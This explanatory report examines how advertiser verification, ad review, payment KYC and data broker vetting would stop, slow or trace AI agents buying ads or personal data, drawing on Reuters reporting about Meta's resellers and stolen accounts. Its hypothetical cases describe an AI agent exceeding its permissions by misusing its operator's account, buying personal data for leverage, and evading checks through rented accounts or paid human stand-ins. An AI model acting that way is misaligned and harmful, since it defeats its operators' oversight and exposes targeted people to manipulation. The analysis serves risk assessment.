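# Advertiser verification, ad review and payment checks as barriers to AI agents that buy ads or personal data

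## What a buyer of ads or personal data must get past

Advertising platforms such as Google and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sell ads aimed at selected people. Data brokers collect and sell personal data about people who are not their customers. Both impose some checks on buyers. A buyer may have to show an identity document, wait while the platform reviews the ad, pay through a bank that verifies its customers' identities, or explain to a salesperson what the data is for.

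Those checks developed around human buyers. Fraudsters still get past them in large numbers. Meta projected that about a tenth of its 2024 revenue would come from ads for scams and banned goods, according to internal documents that Horwitz (2025) reported on for Reuters, though the company has since said the true figure was lower. AI agents are a newer kind of buyer. They are programs, usually built on a large language model, that pursue a goal over many steps and can use tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card. How well the checks would stop, slow or expose an agent depends on which ones it meets and whose account and money it uses.

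An agent that does what its operator asks will buy ads for the operator's ordinary reasons. An agent pursuing aims its operator did not choose is more worrying. It might buy ads to reach people who have never heard of the advertiser, with a different message for each group, such as the employees of one firm or the voters in one district. It might buy a broker's file on people whose help or silence would be useful to it, to learn things such as where they live, what they earn and how to contact them. These motives are conjecture, by analogy with human buyers. *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel* (Sherman, Barton and colleagues, 2023), a Duke University study whose researchers bought such data themselves, lists profiling, blackmail and information campaigns among the uses a hostile buyer could make of it, none of which requires the buyer to be human.

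### Buying an ad

Opening an account is quick. According to Google, an advertiser signing up for Google Ads gives a business name and web address, picks campaign goals and a budget, and enters payment details. Depending on the country, the advertiser can pay by card, PayPal or bank account. None of these steps requires an identity document.

A platform may later make that demand through advertiser verification, which checks that the person or company behind an ad account exists and is who it says it is. Google intends to verify every advertiser eventually. In the meantime, it selects accounts for reasons including suspicious behaviour, ads for industries such as financial services, and the use of features that other advertisers have often misused, according to Google's *Advertiser verification*. An individual may have to send a government photo ID and record a video selfie, while a company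 may have to send its registration papers, according to Google's *Tasks required for Advertiser verification*. The name on the documents must match the name on the billing profile. Google pauses the account if the advertiser misses a deadline, but an advertiser that hasn't been given one can keep running ads unverified.

Meta also requires extra verification from advertisers whose behaviour looks suspicious and those in categories that scammers favour, according to its *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*. Advertisers must complete a separate political-ad authorisation, which checks their identity and location, before running ads about elections or social issues. An advertiser can also hire an agency to run its ads from an agency account. Google asks for details of both the agency and the client when it verifies agencies.

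After getting an account, the buyer chooses an audience, usually by place, age and interests. The buyer can also upload a list of identifiers, such as email addresses, which the platform matches against its own users to create a custom audience. The buyer then supplies the ad, including its text, its pictures and the address of its landing page, the web page people reach by clicking the ad.

The platform next carries out ad review, a mostly automated inspection of the ad, the page it leads to and the account behind it. According to Google's *About the ad review process*, review starts automatically whenever an advertiser creates or edits an ad. It covers the headline, description, keywords, images, video and destination, and for most ads it finishes within one business day. An ad that passes is marked "Eligible" and starts to run, while one that fails is marked "Disapproved" and cannot appear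 anywhere. Meta's review usually finishes within 24 hours and covers the targeting as well as the content. Meta can review an ad again at any time after it goes live.

An ad that passes review can compete for space in an auction, which is run anew for each search. Google's *The ad auction* gives the example of a search for "pizza delivery". In a fraction of a second, the system finds every ad whose keywords match the search, drops those that are ineligible (because they target another country, for instance) or below a minimum quality, and ranks the rest. The ranking depends on the bid, the quality of the ad and landing page, and the context of the search, so the highest bidder does not always come first. For an honest advertiser, the auction only sets the price and position, but a platform can also use it as a check by making it more expensive for an advertiser it suspects to win.

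Know-your-customer (KYC) rules oblige banks and payment firms to identify their customers and watch their transactions. In the US, *Customer identification program requirements for banks* (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations) requires a bank to collect a customer's name, address, identification number (a taxpayer number for US customers) and, for an individual, date of birth before it opens an account. The bank must then verify enough of this to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is, and it must keep the identifying information for five years after the account closes. An ad platform that accepts a card doesn't do these checks itself, but it benefits somewhat from them. The purchase leaves a trail of payment records that link it to a card, to a bank account or wallet, and to a legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation that a court could hold responsible.

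Ads also leave a public record in ad libraries, which are searchable databases of the ads a platform has run. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users to keep one (Lewis Silkin, 2026). Each ad must stay in the database until a year after it last appeared, according to the text of the law in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 39 DSA*. Meta's library shows every ad now running on its services. It keeps ads about elections and social issues for seven years, along with a spending range, a description of who saw each ad and the names of those responsible for it. Google publishes a verified advertiser's name, location and ads, along with any name changes and any ads or accounts that Google has taken down for legal or policy reasons.

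### Buying a file about people

Buying data from a broker takes fewer steps than buying ads. Sellers are easy to find, partly because some governments publish lists of them. California requires businesses to register every year if they knowingly collect and sell personal information about consumers with whom they have no direct relationship, according to *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)* by CalPrivacy, the state's privacy regulator. Sherman and colleagues compiled a list of 561 broker websites from California's register and a similar one in Vermont.

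A purchase usually begins with an email. Of the 12 American brokers that Sherman and colleagues first approached, six wanted a phone call before they would move to a sale. Some brokers asked how the buyer would use the data, or wanted to see a sample of the letter that people on the list would receive. Some wanted a signed nondisclosure agreement, and one of these asked for the organisation's legal name, state of incorporation and billing address to draft it. Brokers vet customers by asking who is buying and for what purpose, but no general standard sets the questions they should ask.

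The rest of the purchase works like an ordinary sale. The buyer picks data fields from a menu and gets a quote. One broker charged an extra half cent per person for date of birth and one cent for net worth. The broker then sends an invoice, which requires a name and a billing address. The buyer pays by card, bank transfer or another common method, and the broker sends a spreadsheet. The Duke team placed eight orders at prices from $0.12 to $0.32 per person, and the cheapest order came to $600 for 5,000 people.

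Buying personal data from a broker lacks several of the checks and records involved in buying ads. There is no ad to review, and no public library shows who bought what. California now requires brokers to disclose whether they have shared data with certain kinds of recipient, including foreign actors and developers of generative AI, but these disclosures don't name customers. That leaves the payment trail and any notes the broker kept.

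Purchased personal data can also be used to target ads. One broker asked the Duke researchers whether they planned to use their file for emails, postal mail or "online matching", which is how a purchased list can become a custom audience. A buyer who passes the broker's shorter series of checks can therefore start the ad platform's longer series with its targets already chosen.

### Whose account, whose money

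A delegated agent works through an account that its human operator opened and can close. For example, the owner of a garden centre might give an agent the login to the shop's ad account and tell it to bring in customers. As long as the agent does as it is told, the purchase is the owner's for the purposes of the checks, because the owner has passed any verification, the owner's bank knows the owner, and the ads serve the owner's purpose. Advertisers already place ads through software, and according to Meta's *Bidding*, the company's auction works the same way for those ads as for any others.

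The same agent, with the same login, could also misuse the operator's account by running ads the operator never asked for. The account would still pass an identity check, because the identity behind it is real. Only a check on the ad's content, its audience or the amount spent, or an operator who reads the card statement, could catch the misuse.

An AI agent acting alone has no human operator behind the purchase and must obtain an account and money itself. It has no date of birth, taxpayer number or face to show in a video selfie. To pass a check that asks for these, it would need somebody else's identity, an invented one, or a person willing to stand in for it. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, published by the American bank supervisors' body FFIEC, says that when an agent, in the legal sense, opens an account on another person's behalf, the bank must identify that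 other person. The guidance is not about software, but its logic applies well enough to an AI agent acting for a garden centre, which has an owner to identify, whereas an AI agent acting alone has nobody to name.

### What a check can do

A check can work in four ways: it can prevent a purchase, delay it or add to its cost, detect that something is wrong, or attribute the purchase to a legal person. A single check may do more than one of these, and its effects may differ between buyers.

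Suppose the garden centre's agent decides, for its own reasons, to spend $300 on an ad campaign in the next town, which has 12,000 residents. The ad invites nurses at the local hospital to fill in a paid questionnaire about their work and managers. At an assumed price of $10 per thousand views, $300 buys 30,000 views, or an average of 2.5 per resident.

Advertiser verification does not stop this campaign if the owner completed it last year. Ad review might, since Meta bars ads that ask for private information and its review can extend to the landing page. But Meta typically lets a rejected advertiser edit the ad and submit it again, in which case the rejection only delays the agent. If Meta's systems rate the advertiser as a likely fraudster but with too little certainty for a ban, Meta can make it pay more to win an auction. Horwitz described this practice, which Meta's documents call penalty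 bids. A penalty that doubled the price would cut the campaign to 15,000 views, and whether that matters depends on how many nurses the agent needs.

Once the ad is live, it could be detected if Meta reviews it again, a nurse reports it, or the owner wonders about a $300 charge. The ad is easy to trace to the garden centre, because the payment trail leads there and the ad library may well show the centre's name beside the ad. Tracing it there is useful because the owner can close the account, but the owner did not decide to run the ad.

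If an agent acting alone tries the same $300 plan, verification, which did nothing before, may become the main obstacle. If Google pauses the new account until somebody supplies documents, the campaign cannot start, and even a successful submission can take five business days to clear. If Google sets a deadline instead, some or all of the ads may keep running until then, and the agent could spend the $300 before the deadline arrives. Payment also becomes a barrier, because the agent needs a card or an account that a bank or payment firm has opened for someone. Attribution gets harder because the records lead to the person whose name the agent used, who may be an accomplice or an unwitting victim.

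If either agent wanted a list of the nurses instead, $300 would buy half of the Duke team's cheapest order, if a broker would sell so little. The sale can be prevented only before the transfer, when the broker questions the buyer or during payment. After that, there is very little to detect, because the buyer can use a spreadsheet without anyone else seeing it, whereas an ad has to appear in public to be useful. The broker also cannot take the spreadsheet back.

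## How platforms check who an advertiser is

Advertiser verification can stop an AI agent acting alone only if the platform asks for it. Google plans to ask all advertisers eventually and has already verified those behind most of the ads its users see. Meta mainly asks advertisers who give it some reason for concern.

### Google's procedure

Besides suspicious behaviour and sensitive industries, Google may select an advertiser for verification because its ads appear on searches for a brand name, or because it wants to appeal against a suspension. Google's *Timelines for Advertiser verification* adds advertisers who target ads across national borders and more of the industries that attract scammers, such as travel and technical support. A fake airline helpline would meet several of these criteria. Google would verify the garden centre behind the questionnaire for nurses only in the general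 rollout, unless the account behaved oddly, because it meets none of them.

Google gives some of the advertisers it selects for verification 30 days to submit their documents, with no extensions, and notifies them by email and in their account. It can also pause an account at the outset until the advertiser completes verification. When deciding whether to pause an account, Google may consider regulators' warnings, rulings about the advertiser's business practices, and complaints of impersonation or scams, all of which depend on someone having already noticed a problem. Advertisers without a deadline may see their ads do worse on certain searches until they verify.

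Verification begins with a few questions about what type of organisation the advertiser is and who pays for the ads. Google also puts a minority of advertisers through "business operations verification", in which it asks about their products, their ads and their relationships with other organisations. It may pause an account for this check when the business model is unclear and it suspects the advertiser could cause users physical or financial harm. According to Google, these advertisers must list any marketing agency with access to the account, the owner of the web domain, the business that delivers the product, and anybody else who logs in. They must provide evidence of each relationship, such as a contract, an invoice or an email from the other company.

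This question is the closest Google comes to asking who operates an account, and most advertisers never see it. Google's instructions don't mention AI agents, though an agent from an outside company would arguably belong on the list.

The identity tasks also vary from one account to another, and some are much lighter than photo ID and a video selfie. Google may ask an individual for a phone number from the same country as the payments profile and send a six-digit code to it. In the US, it may ask for a Social Security number. If the advertiser fails five times with the phone number or three times with the Social Security number, Google asks for photo ID instead, which suggests that some individuals pass without showing a document.

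An organisation can give its D-U-N-S number, an identifier from the business-data company Dun & Bradstreet, and Google compares the record for that number with what the advertiser has entered. After three failed attempts, the organisation has to submit its registration documents. Google may also send a code to the organisation's email address or phone to confirm that the person filling in the form belongs to the organisation. This check is compulsory only for advertisers with a deadline. Customers who pay by monthly invoice submit no further documents, according to Google's *How to complete identity verification*, because Google checked their details when it gave them credit.

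Google requires an advertiser's documents to match its payments profile, which records who pays for the account. If the names differ, Google tells the advertiser to edit the profile, so a matching profile isn't independent evidence that the documents are correct.

Another task ties the advertiser to a card or bank account. Google makes a temporary charge of no more than $1.95, and the advertiser enters a six-digit code from the transaction record. This proves that whoever entered the code can see the account's transactions. That could be the owner or anyone the owner allows to see them, including an agent with access to the garden centre's online banking.

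An agency can send its client a link to complete the client's part of verification, or complete it for them, so some clients may never deal with Google directly. Google also checks whether companies in its Partners programme, which gives agencies a special status and benefits, manage ads for outside clients. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Ads Agency and Third-Party Partner Verification Requirement* that a company that fails this check has 30 days to appeal. If Google rejects the appeal, the company loses its partner status, but its ad accounts, campaigns and billing are not affected.

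According to Google's *Ads transparency*, Google's public record of ads labels each advertiser "verified" or "unverified". Unverified advertisers appear under the name and location they entered in their payments profile, so Google may never have checked the name shown. If someone else pays for the ads, the record also names the payer. Advertisers can change the displayed payer name and are responsible for its accuracy.

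Google can pause an account after too many failed verification attempts, and it suspends advertisers who submit false information. When it pauses an account, it may also pause others that share the same payment method, as well as any new accounts the advertiser tries to open. This could stop an agent acting alone from replacing a paused account with a new one.

Google may ask an advertiser to verify again after significant changes, such as a new billing address or an update to the payments profile. But the owner of a verified account can hand the login to another person or an AI agent without changing any of these details.

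### Meta's procedure

Meta knows less about its advertisers at the start. Horwitz reported that a customer needs only a user account to buy most ads. Opening one takes an email address or phone number, plus a name and birthdate that Meta may never verify. A banned advertiser can sign up again with a new account.

When Meta decides whom to verify, it also considers where advertisers deliver ads and whether they have broken its rules before, according to its *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026). The requirements differ by country. Meta requires advertisers who reach people in Thailand and meet its "risk criteria" to verify who benefits from their ads and who pays for them (Hyde-Carter, *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Select Advertisers Delivering Ads to Thailand*, 2025). It shows both names on the ad and in its ad library. The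 advertisers had seven days to comply before they lost the ability to reach Thai users, according to the trade news site PPC Land (2026).

In India, anyone advertising securities or investments has to supply registration details from the national securities regulator (Barua, 2025, *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Advertisers Targeting Users in India*). Advertisers who are exempt from registration can complete an identity or business check instead.

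Asking about the beneficiary as well as the payer is useful when one company advertises for another. It would do little against an agent misusing the garden centre's account, because the garden centre would be listed as both.

Meta's list of accepted documents for general account checks, which isn't specific to advertisers, ranges from government photo ID to a magazine subscription or a piece of mail with the person's name on it. Meta warns businesses that they can lose their verified status for giving false or misleading information. It also sells businesses a verification badge, which combines an identity check with better customer support, for up to $349.99 a month.

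Meta defends selective verification by arguing that honest small businesses pose little risk. When reporters asked why it wasn't aiming to verify everyone, the company said that verification works best as part of a "multi-layered, risk-based approach", according to The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads*. This approach spares many advertisers paperwork, but it can't be better than the system that decides whom to check, which was presumably trained mostly on fraud cases. An agent with an unusual purpose may not resemble a fraudster, in which case the platform won't ask it for documents. Verifying everyone removes that weakness, but only for advertisers the platform has already checked.

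Some evidence suggests that fraudsters notice the difference between platforms. Propellerfish, a London consultancy that Meta hired to study its Chinese ad business, found that would-be abusers considered Meta's enforcement inconsistent. It described TikTok as "stricter" and said Google required thorough identity checks. Meta's own staff reviewed online communities of fraudsters in April 2025 and concluded that scams were easier to advertise on Meta than on Google. They gave no reasons in their document, so verification may be only part of the explanation.

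### How much advertising the checks cover

Google reports high verification coverage, but its figures measure different things. Horwitz reported that Google said in 2025 it had verified more than 90% of advertisers. According to PPC Land's description of Google's 2024 ads safety report, an average of more than 90% of the *ads that users saw* came from verified advertisers. More recent regional figures for ads seen are higher, at more than 98% in the EU, according to Google's *Expanding financial advertiser verification across Europe*, and 98% in Australia in 2025, according to Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them*.

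Meta measures its verification coverage by share of ad revenue. Meta's Rima Amin told an industry conference that verified advertisers brought in 55% of that revenue in 2024 and 70% in 2025, according to The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads 'might' have accounted for* (2026). The company aims to reach 90% by the end of 2026. It hasn't disclosed exactly how it will verify the additional advertisers, as PPC Land noted, so verified advertisers at Meta may not have gone through the same checks as those at Google.

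A share of revenue can differ greatly from a share of advertisers, because a few advertisers spend far more than the rest. On a platform with 1,000 advertisers, ten might spend $90,000 each while the other 990 spend $100,000 between them, or about $101 each. If the platform verified only the top ten, it could truthfully say that 90% of its revenue came from verified advertisers, even though it had verified only 1% of its advertisers.

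Meta's actual ad revenue is also spread unevenly across advertisers. In mid-2024 its two largest advertisers, the Chinese retailers Shein and Temu, together spent $17 million a day on Facebook and Instagram, according to documents that Horwitz saw. Over a full year that would be about $6.2 billion, or nearly 4% of Meta's 2024 revenue.

At Meta's 2024 revenue, the last 10% is roughly $16 billion, enough to pay for about 55 million campaigns the size of the garden centre agent's $300 one. A figure based on the share of ads seen has a similar problem, because a campaign that reaches one town adds very little to the total.

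Meta expects the advertisers behind this unverified share to pose little risk, and gives a neighbourhood ice cream shop as an example. The garden centre fits that description, and so would an invented one, at least until Meta had a reason to look more closely.

Unverified newcomers have a poor record. An internal Meta analysis from 2022, reported by Horwitz, found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, replied that the company routinely disables such accounts, some on the day they are created. Both statements can be true, because the 70% counts advertisers rather than spending, and these advertisers may have spent very little before Meta removed them. The figure also includes merchants whose products were merely bad. Stone did not say how many of the accounts survived or for how long.

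An agent acting alone would join this group when it opened an account, and Meta has good reason to watch the group closely. A delegated agent uses an existing account, so it starts with that account's age and good record.

### What a passed check proves

A passed check proves that a document or a database record matched a name at one moment. It doesn't show what the advertiser intends to do or who operates the account now, since the owner may have handed it over or somebody may have rented or hijacked it. Google says in its own terms that it makes its "best efforts" to verify the information but doesn't guarantee an advertiser's content or activity.

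Meta's experience with Chinese advertising agencies suggests that verifying an advertiser's identity does little to predict whether its ads will follow the rules. Meta stopped verifying new agencies in China in 2023 because of the harm they were causing, but later lifted the freeze. In 2024 the agencies it had newly verified brought in advertising worth $240 million a year, and Meta determined that half of it broke its safety rules. Meta then reimposed the freeze.

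Matching a company's name to its registration papers can miss a false address. Beijing Tengze Technology was one of Meta's 200 largest advertisers in the world, and Meta found that more than half its ads broke the rules on deceptive practices. The company appeared in Chinese business records, but its listed address did not exist. When Reuters went to find it, the search led to a residential street in a mountain town nearly two hours from Beijing.

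Verification is still useful after an advertiser has caused harm. If a platform bans a verified advertiser, that advertiser should find it harder to return under the same name, and victims or police have somebody to look for, provided the identity wasn't stolen.

### Forged documents and official registers

Propellerfish reported that people placing illicit ads from China used AI tools to generate fake documents in case Meta tried to verify them. This is good evidence that fraudsters use such documents, but it doesn't show how often they get past the checks. Google's and Meta's instructions to advertisers don't give a detection rate for forged documents or synthetic faces, so we can't assume that the checks catch most forgeries or that AI has made the checks useless.

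For business operations verification, Google requires photos or scans of physical documents and generally refuses screenshots and digital IDs. It is therefore still checking only a picture of the document. A video selfie should make it harder to use someone else's genuine ID, because the face has to match the photo. It offers less protection against a false ID, because a match then shows only that two unverified images are of the same face.

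Checking an outside record can catch a forged certificate that looks convincing, because the forgery doesn't add the company to a regulator's list. The Social Security and D-U-N-S checks use outside records, as does the Indian requirement for investment ads. An impostor might still use the details of a real company, so it also matters whether the platform confirms that the applicant belongs to that company.

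Google has gone furthest with this approach in finance. It introduced financial services verification in 2022, on top of the ordinary identity check, and extended it to 24 more European countries on July 23, 2026. Advertisers there first apply to G2, an outside compliance firm, which asks what services they offer, whether they are licensed and what their registration number is, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Expands Financial Advertiser Verification In Europe* (2026). They must show that the relevant regulator authorises them or that they are exempt, then apply to Google with a code from G2.

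Google says it checks these credentials directly against the official registers. Advertisers have 30 days to complete the process before Google restricts their financial ads. Google credits the programme with helping to block or remove 327.8 million unauthorised financial ads worldwide, but we can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many got through.

The US and Canada are due to follow in early 2027. In the US, Google is working with the American Bankers Association, the banks' trade group, and plans to use the association's registry to confirm that a bank is authorised before running its ads, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Financial Services Verification Program For US & Canada*. Google is still discussing the details with the Canadian Bankers Association and will adapt the process to each country's rules.

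This should make it considerably harder for a human or an AI to advertise as an American bank without being one. It will make no difference to ads that need no licence, such as the one for the nurses' questionnaire. Google has no regulator to consult about that ad, so it would have to rely on the ordinary identity check and its review of the ad.

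## Rented, shared and hijacked ad accounts

People can avoid verification by renting someone else's verified account, using one that an agency shares with its clients, or stealing one. Much of what outsiders know about renting and sharing concerns Meta, because in 2025 Horwitz and a Reuters colleague, Engen Tham, reviewed the company's internal documents on its Chinese ad business.

### How Meta sells ads in China

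China blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies use them to advertise to people abroad. Meta sells most of these ads through 11 large Chinese agencies, its "top-tier resellers", and pays them a commission of about 10%, according to Horwitz. The resellers place ads for clients through agency accounts. They can also share those accounts with smaller, second-tier agencies, which find their own clients. Those clients never deal with Meta or the top-tier reseller, so Meta can know which reseller an account belongs to without knowing who wanted the ad. Propellerfish considered the system impossible for Meta to police closely and called buying an account "trivially easy".

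Meta also treats agency accounts more leniently when an ad looks suspicious. If its automated systems flag an ad from an ordinary account, they often shut it down at once. An ad from a top-tier agency's account stays live until a human has looked at it, which can take days or never happen. Meta calls this "mistake prevention", and it presumably saves some honest advertisers from losing sales to a false alarm. But Meta's staff acknowledged in one document that the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a massive audience. Yinolink, an official Meta partner, promised on its website that clients would have an "80% lower chance of suspension" than with regular agents.

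Meta calculated that about 19% of its Chinese revenue in 2024, or more than $3 billion, came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special anti-fraud team cut the share to 9% in the second half of that year. Meta then asked the team to pause, after what a document described as "follow-up from Zuck", and later disbanded the team. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone, Meta's spokesperson, said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including China.

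These figures suggest that Meta can halve the abuse within months, but that the gains don't last once it stops trying. The team may not explain all of the fall and later rise, because Meta also lifted its freeze on new Chinese agencies around the time it disbanded the team.

In May 2025, during another spike in violations, Meta's staff sampled Chinese ads and found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in the previous month. More than 75% of that spending came from accounts with partner protection. Most Chinese advertising goes through the agencies, so this doesn't prove that protection encourages abuse. If protected accounts made up the same share of all Chinese ad spending, they would be breaking the rules at the same rate as the rest.

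Meta's reaction to the sample is stronger evidence of a problem. When an employee asked whether the company would punish the agencies that controlled the accounts, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing only a small portion of the accounts, responsible for $2.8 million of the $28 million, and expected the advertisers to come back through other accounts. Meta told Reuters that these numbers weren't final and that it had removed many dozens of accounts. It also said it had blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese partners over 18 months, usually before users saw them.

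### A reporter buys banned ads

In November 2025, Horwitz tested the system by trying to advertise a get-rich-quick scheme. He set up a flimsy website for an invented cryptocurrency business, then contacted three resellers: Bluefocus Agency in Vietnam, Green Orange in Hong Kong and Uproas in Estonia. Meta had certified the first two as "Badged Partners" and described such firms in its public directory as "trusted experts".

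Horwitz gave his real name. All three resellers first asked whether he intended to follow Meta's advertising rules. He said he didn't, and all three accepted him anyway. They charged him a slightly higher commission, plus a sign-up fee of $30 or less per account, all payable in advance in cryptocurrency. Each set up an account for him within hours of his payment, and he could see on each account which company had supplied it. One came from GatherOne and another from a unit of Cheetah Mobile, both among Meta's leading Chinese partners. The third came from an entity called Coty Tuqa, which Meta said was not an official partner.

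In his ads, Horwitz asked people whether they wanted to earn 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. Meta began approving the ads within 20 minutes. They ran for about a week, reached more than 20,000 users in the US, Europe, India and Brazil, and drew more than three dozen inquiries. Horwitz answered these by explaining that he was a reporter. He had planned to spend about $300, the same amount the garden centre agent had budgeted for its ads to nurses.

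Meta did stop him from advertising in Taiwan and Singapore, where the law requires platforms to verify advertisers. Renting accounts didn't get him around that requirement, presumably because the accounts had not met it.

The test was small, but all three resellers accepted a customer who had said he would break the rules. A customer who hid that intention would presumably have had no more trouble. The test is weaker evidence about mistake prevention. Horwitz confirmed in an earlier trial that Meta often immediately shut down flagged ads from outside the agency system, but he doesn't say whether Meta's systems ever flagged the ads he ran through the resellers, which may simply have passed review.

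### Meta's action against account renters

Meta forbids its Chinese partners from working with agencies outside China, according to Stone, so at least two of the three resellers should not have had those accounts to offer. After Reuters showed Meta what its badged partners were selling, the company deleted the partner directory and began reviewing the partner programme.

In February 2026, Meta sent cease-and-desist letters to eight former partners. According to Meta (2026), some had rented out trusted accounts to help clients evade enforcement, and others had sold fake services for restoring banned accounts. Meta threatened to sue any that didn't comply and said it was improving how it vets partners.

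Meta had more than 2,000 partners as of December 2025, so eight is a small share. The total comes from County of Santa Clara's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026), a lawsuit that the Californian county filed against Meta in May. The county alleges that several firms openly advertised account rentals, one of them in its entry in Meta's own directory. It also alleges that Meta chose partners partly for their spending. To earn a badge in one specialty, a firm had to show that its ad accounts had spent at least $2 million in 180 days. Deleting the directory made these firms harder to find but didn't take away their accounts.

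The big resellers have continued to place banned ads. Tech Transparency Project's *Meta's Chinese Partner Behind Deluge of Nudify Ads* identified 210 Facebook pages that named GatherOne as both advertiser and payer in the EU, where platforms must disclose who is behind an ad. The pages had run 30,800 ads for AI apps. More than 7,600 of these were for apps that the researchers confirmed could make fake nude images of women, which Meta doesn't allow. Many of the pages seemed to belong to invented people or businesses. One was listed as a tempura restaurant but had no photo, posts or contact details.

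Meta removed ads from 179 of the 210 pages for breaking its rules, but at least two dozen pages kept advertising afterwards. GatherOne said it follows Meta's policies and has stopped opening ad accounts for "nudify" and face-swap services (Los Angeles Times, *China-linked AI ‘nudify’ ads flooded Facebook and Instagram, watchdog says*, 2026). In September, the same researchers traced several ads containing child sexual abuse imagery to other top-tier resellers, including one that the Chinese government controls (Tech Transparency Project, *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, 2026).

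The disclosures on GatherOne's ads may well have been accurate, in that GatherOne placed and paid for the ads, but they didn't name the client. If an AI agent became a client of a second-tier agency, the public record could similarly show a real company's name on an ad whose origin that company might not know.

### Stolen accounts

Thieves also supply this market. They usually start by sending a business an email that appears to come from the platform and warns that it is about to lose its account. The link leads to a fake login page that collects the owner's password and one-time login code. *AccountDumpling*, an investigation by the security firm Guardio, reports that a Vietnamese-linked operation used this method to take over about 30,000 Facebook accounts and sold stolen accounts through its own online shop. The operation sent its emails through a genuine Google service, which helped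 them get past spam filters.

Some of the fake pages also asked for a photo of the owner's government ID, according to The Hacker News (2026). From about November 2025 to June 2026, another campaign used a fake offer of verification to collect images of IDs and passports from Meta's business users, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Attacks Targeted Facebook Users With Fake Verification Offer*. A thief who has both the login and the ID may be able to pass a later identity check, at least where a photo of a document is enough.

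The problem extends beyond Meta. A similar attack targeted TikTok's business accounts in early 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *New Phishing Campaign Targets TikTok for Business Accounts, Bypasses Two-Factor Authentication* (2026). Sellers also advertise Google Ads accounts on the messaging app Telegram.

*Ad Account Theft* (Mendahun, 2026) reports that the email-security company Mimecast has detected 6.4 million attempts to steal Meta and Google ad accounts in four years. Mimecast detected these attempts among its own customers, so we can't infer how many accounts thieves took. Detections reached a record 1.86 million in the second half of 2025, even though Vietnam had prosecuted 23 people that May over one of the main account-stealing programs. They fell to about 349,000 in the first half of 2026. Mimecast can't tell whether further arrests, changes in its detection or the time of year caused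 the drop.

Buyers mostly want an account's reputation. According to Mendahun, platforms review established accounts less strictly than new ones, and older accounts with a longer history sell for two to four times as much. Mimecast has no inside knowledge of how the platforms score accounts, but the price difference suggests that buyers, who can see which ads get through, also believe established accounts are reviewed less strictly.

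In 2026, one online shop listed aged accounts for Meta's Business Manager, which companies use to control their pages and ad accounts, at about $6 to $50. A Telegram channel charged about $270, or $200 each in bulk, for Google Ads accounts that had already spent $1,000 to $2,000 on ads. It promised a replacement if Google banned the account before the buyer's first ad ran. Buyers often cannot tell whether such an account is stolen, fake or honestly opened and resold.

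A business whose account is hijacked can usually cancel the card within hours or days, but getting the account back often takes weeks or months. In the meantime, the thieves add their own administrators, often reduce the owner's access instead of removing it, and pay for ads with other cards. The account may also contain custom audiences, which would let an intruder advertise to the owner's customers without buying any data about them.

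### What the market offers an agent acting alone

An AI agent acting alone might not need an identity document to get an account in this market. Horwitz arranged everything by text message and doesn't mention any reseller asking him for identification, so an agent that could hold a text conversation and send cryptocurrency could probably have bought the same accounts. A $30 fee would add a tenth to the cost of the $300 campaign aimed at nurses, before commission, and the account would take a few hours to arrive. The agent may find it harder to get the money than the account.

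People in this market also recruit others to help create accounts. After Horwitz first contacted Bluefocus, somebody using the firm's official WhatsApp account offered him $500 to help create fake American accounts. He declined, but an agent with money could make a similar offer to someone willing to open an account in their own name. That person could pass a video selfie check with their own face and identity document.

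If an agent rented an ad account, the person renting it out would be a witness, able to see which ads ran and holding the agent's messages. That person could also cut off access partway through a campaign, or keep the agent's deposit and deliver nothing, and the agent couldn't take them to court. Human fraudsters still rent accounts despite the risk of being cheated.

Few sellers are likely to come forward. The resellers Horwitz approached were untroubled by an obvious investment scam, so a paid questionnaire for nurses probably wouldn't alarm them. They also have their own breach of Meta's rules to hide. Someone who opened a single account as a favour, or for $500, has less to protect and might talk more readily once the police called. But if the deal was done entirely by text, even a helpful seller might be able only to describe the ad and hand over the messages, without having realised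 that the customer was software.

The owner of a stolen account may notice within a day and has a strong reason to report the theft. That may still be too late, because Meta approved Horwitz's ads in minutes and a $300 campaign can end before support staff respond.

Investigators have sometimes linked accounts to one another. The security company Gen Digital studied 14.5 million ads on Meta's platforms in the EU and UK over 23 days and found that ten advertisers had placed more than 56% of the scam ads, according to The Hacker News. Gen Digital traced repeated campaigns to shared payment details and technical infrastructure in China and Hong Kong. An agent that rented one account for one campaign would leave much less of a pattern, and investigators would depend more on the seller's memory or records.

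## What happened where verification became compulsory

Meta has to verify every advertiser in Taiwan and Singapore, the two places where Horwitz couldn't run his ads. They are the best available tests of universal verification. Taiwan's record is fuller because both Meta and the government counted scam ads there.

### The rules in Taiwan and Singapore

Taiwan began with financial ads. In 2023, after scammers used fake celebrity endorsements to sell investments, it amended its Securities Investment Trust and Consulting Act to require real-name registration for online investment ads (Taipei Times, 2023). Most public information about Meta's response comes from internal documents that Horwitz described in a later Reuters story, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Regulators told Meta to verify financial advertisers and respond to fraud reports within 24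 hours. Meta asked for more time and got it, but months later it still hadn't satisfied them.

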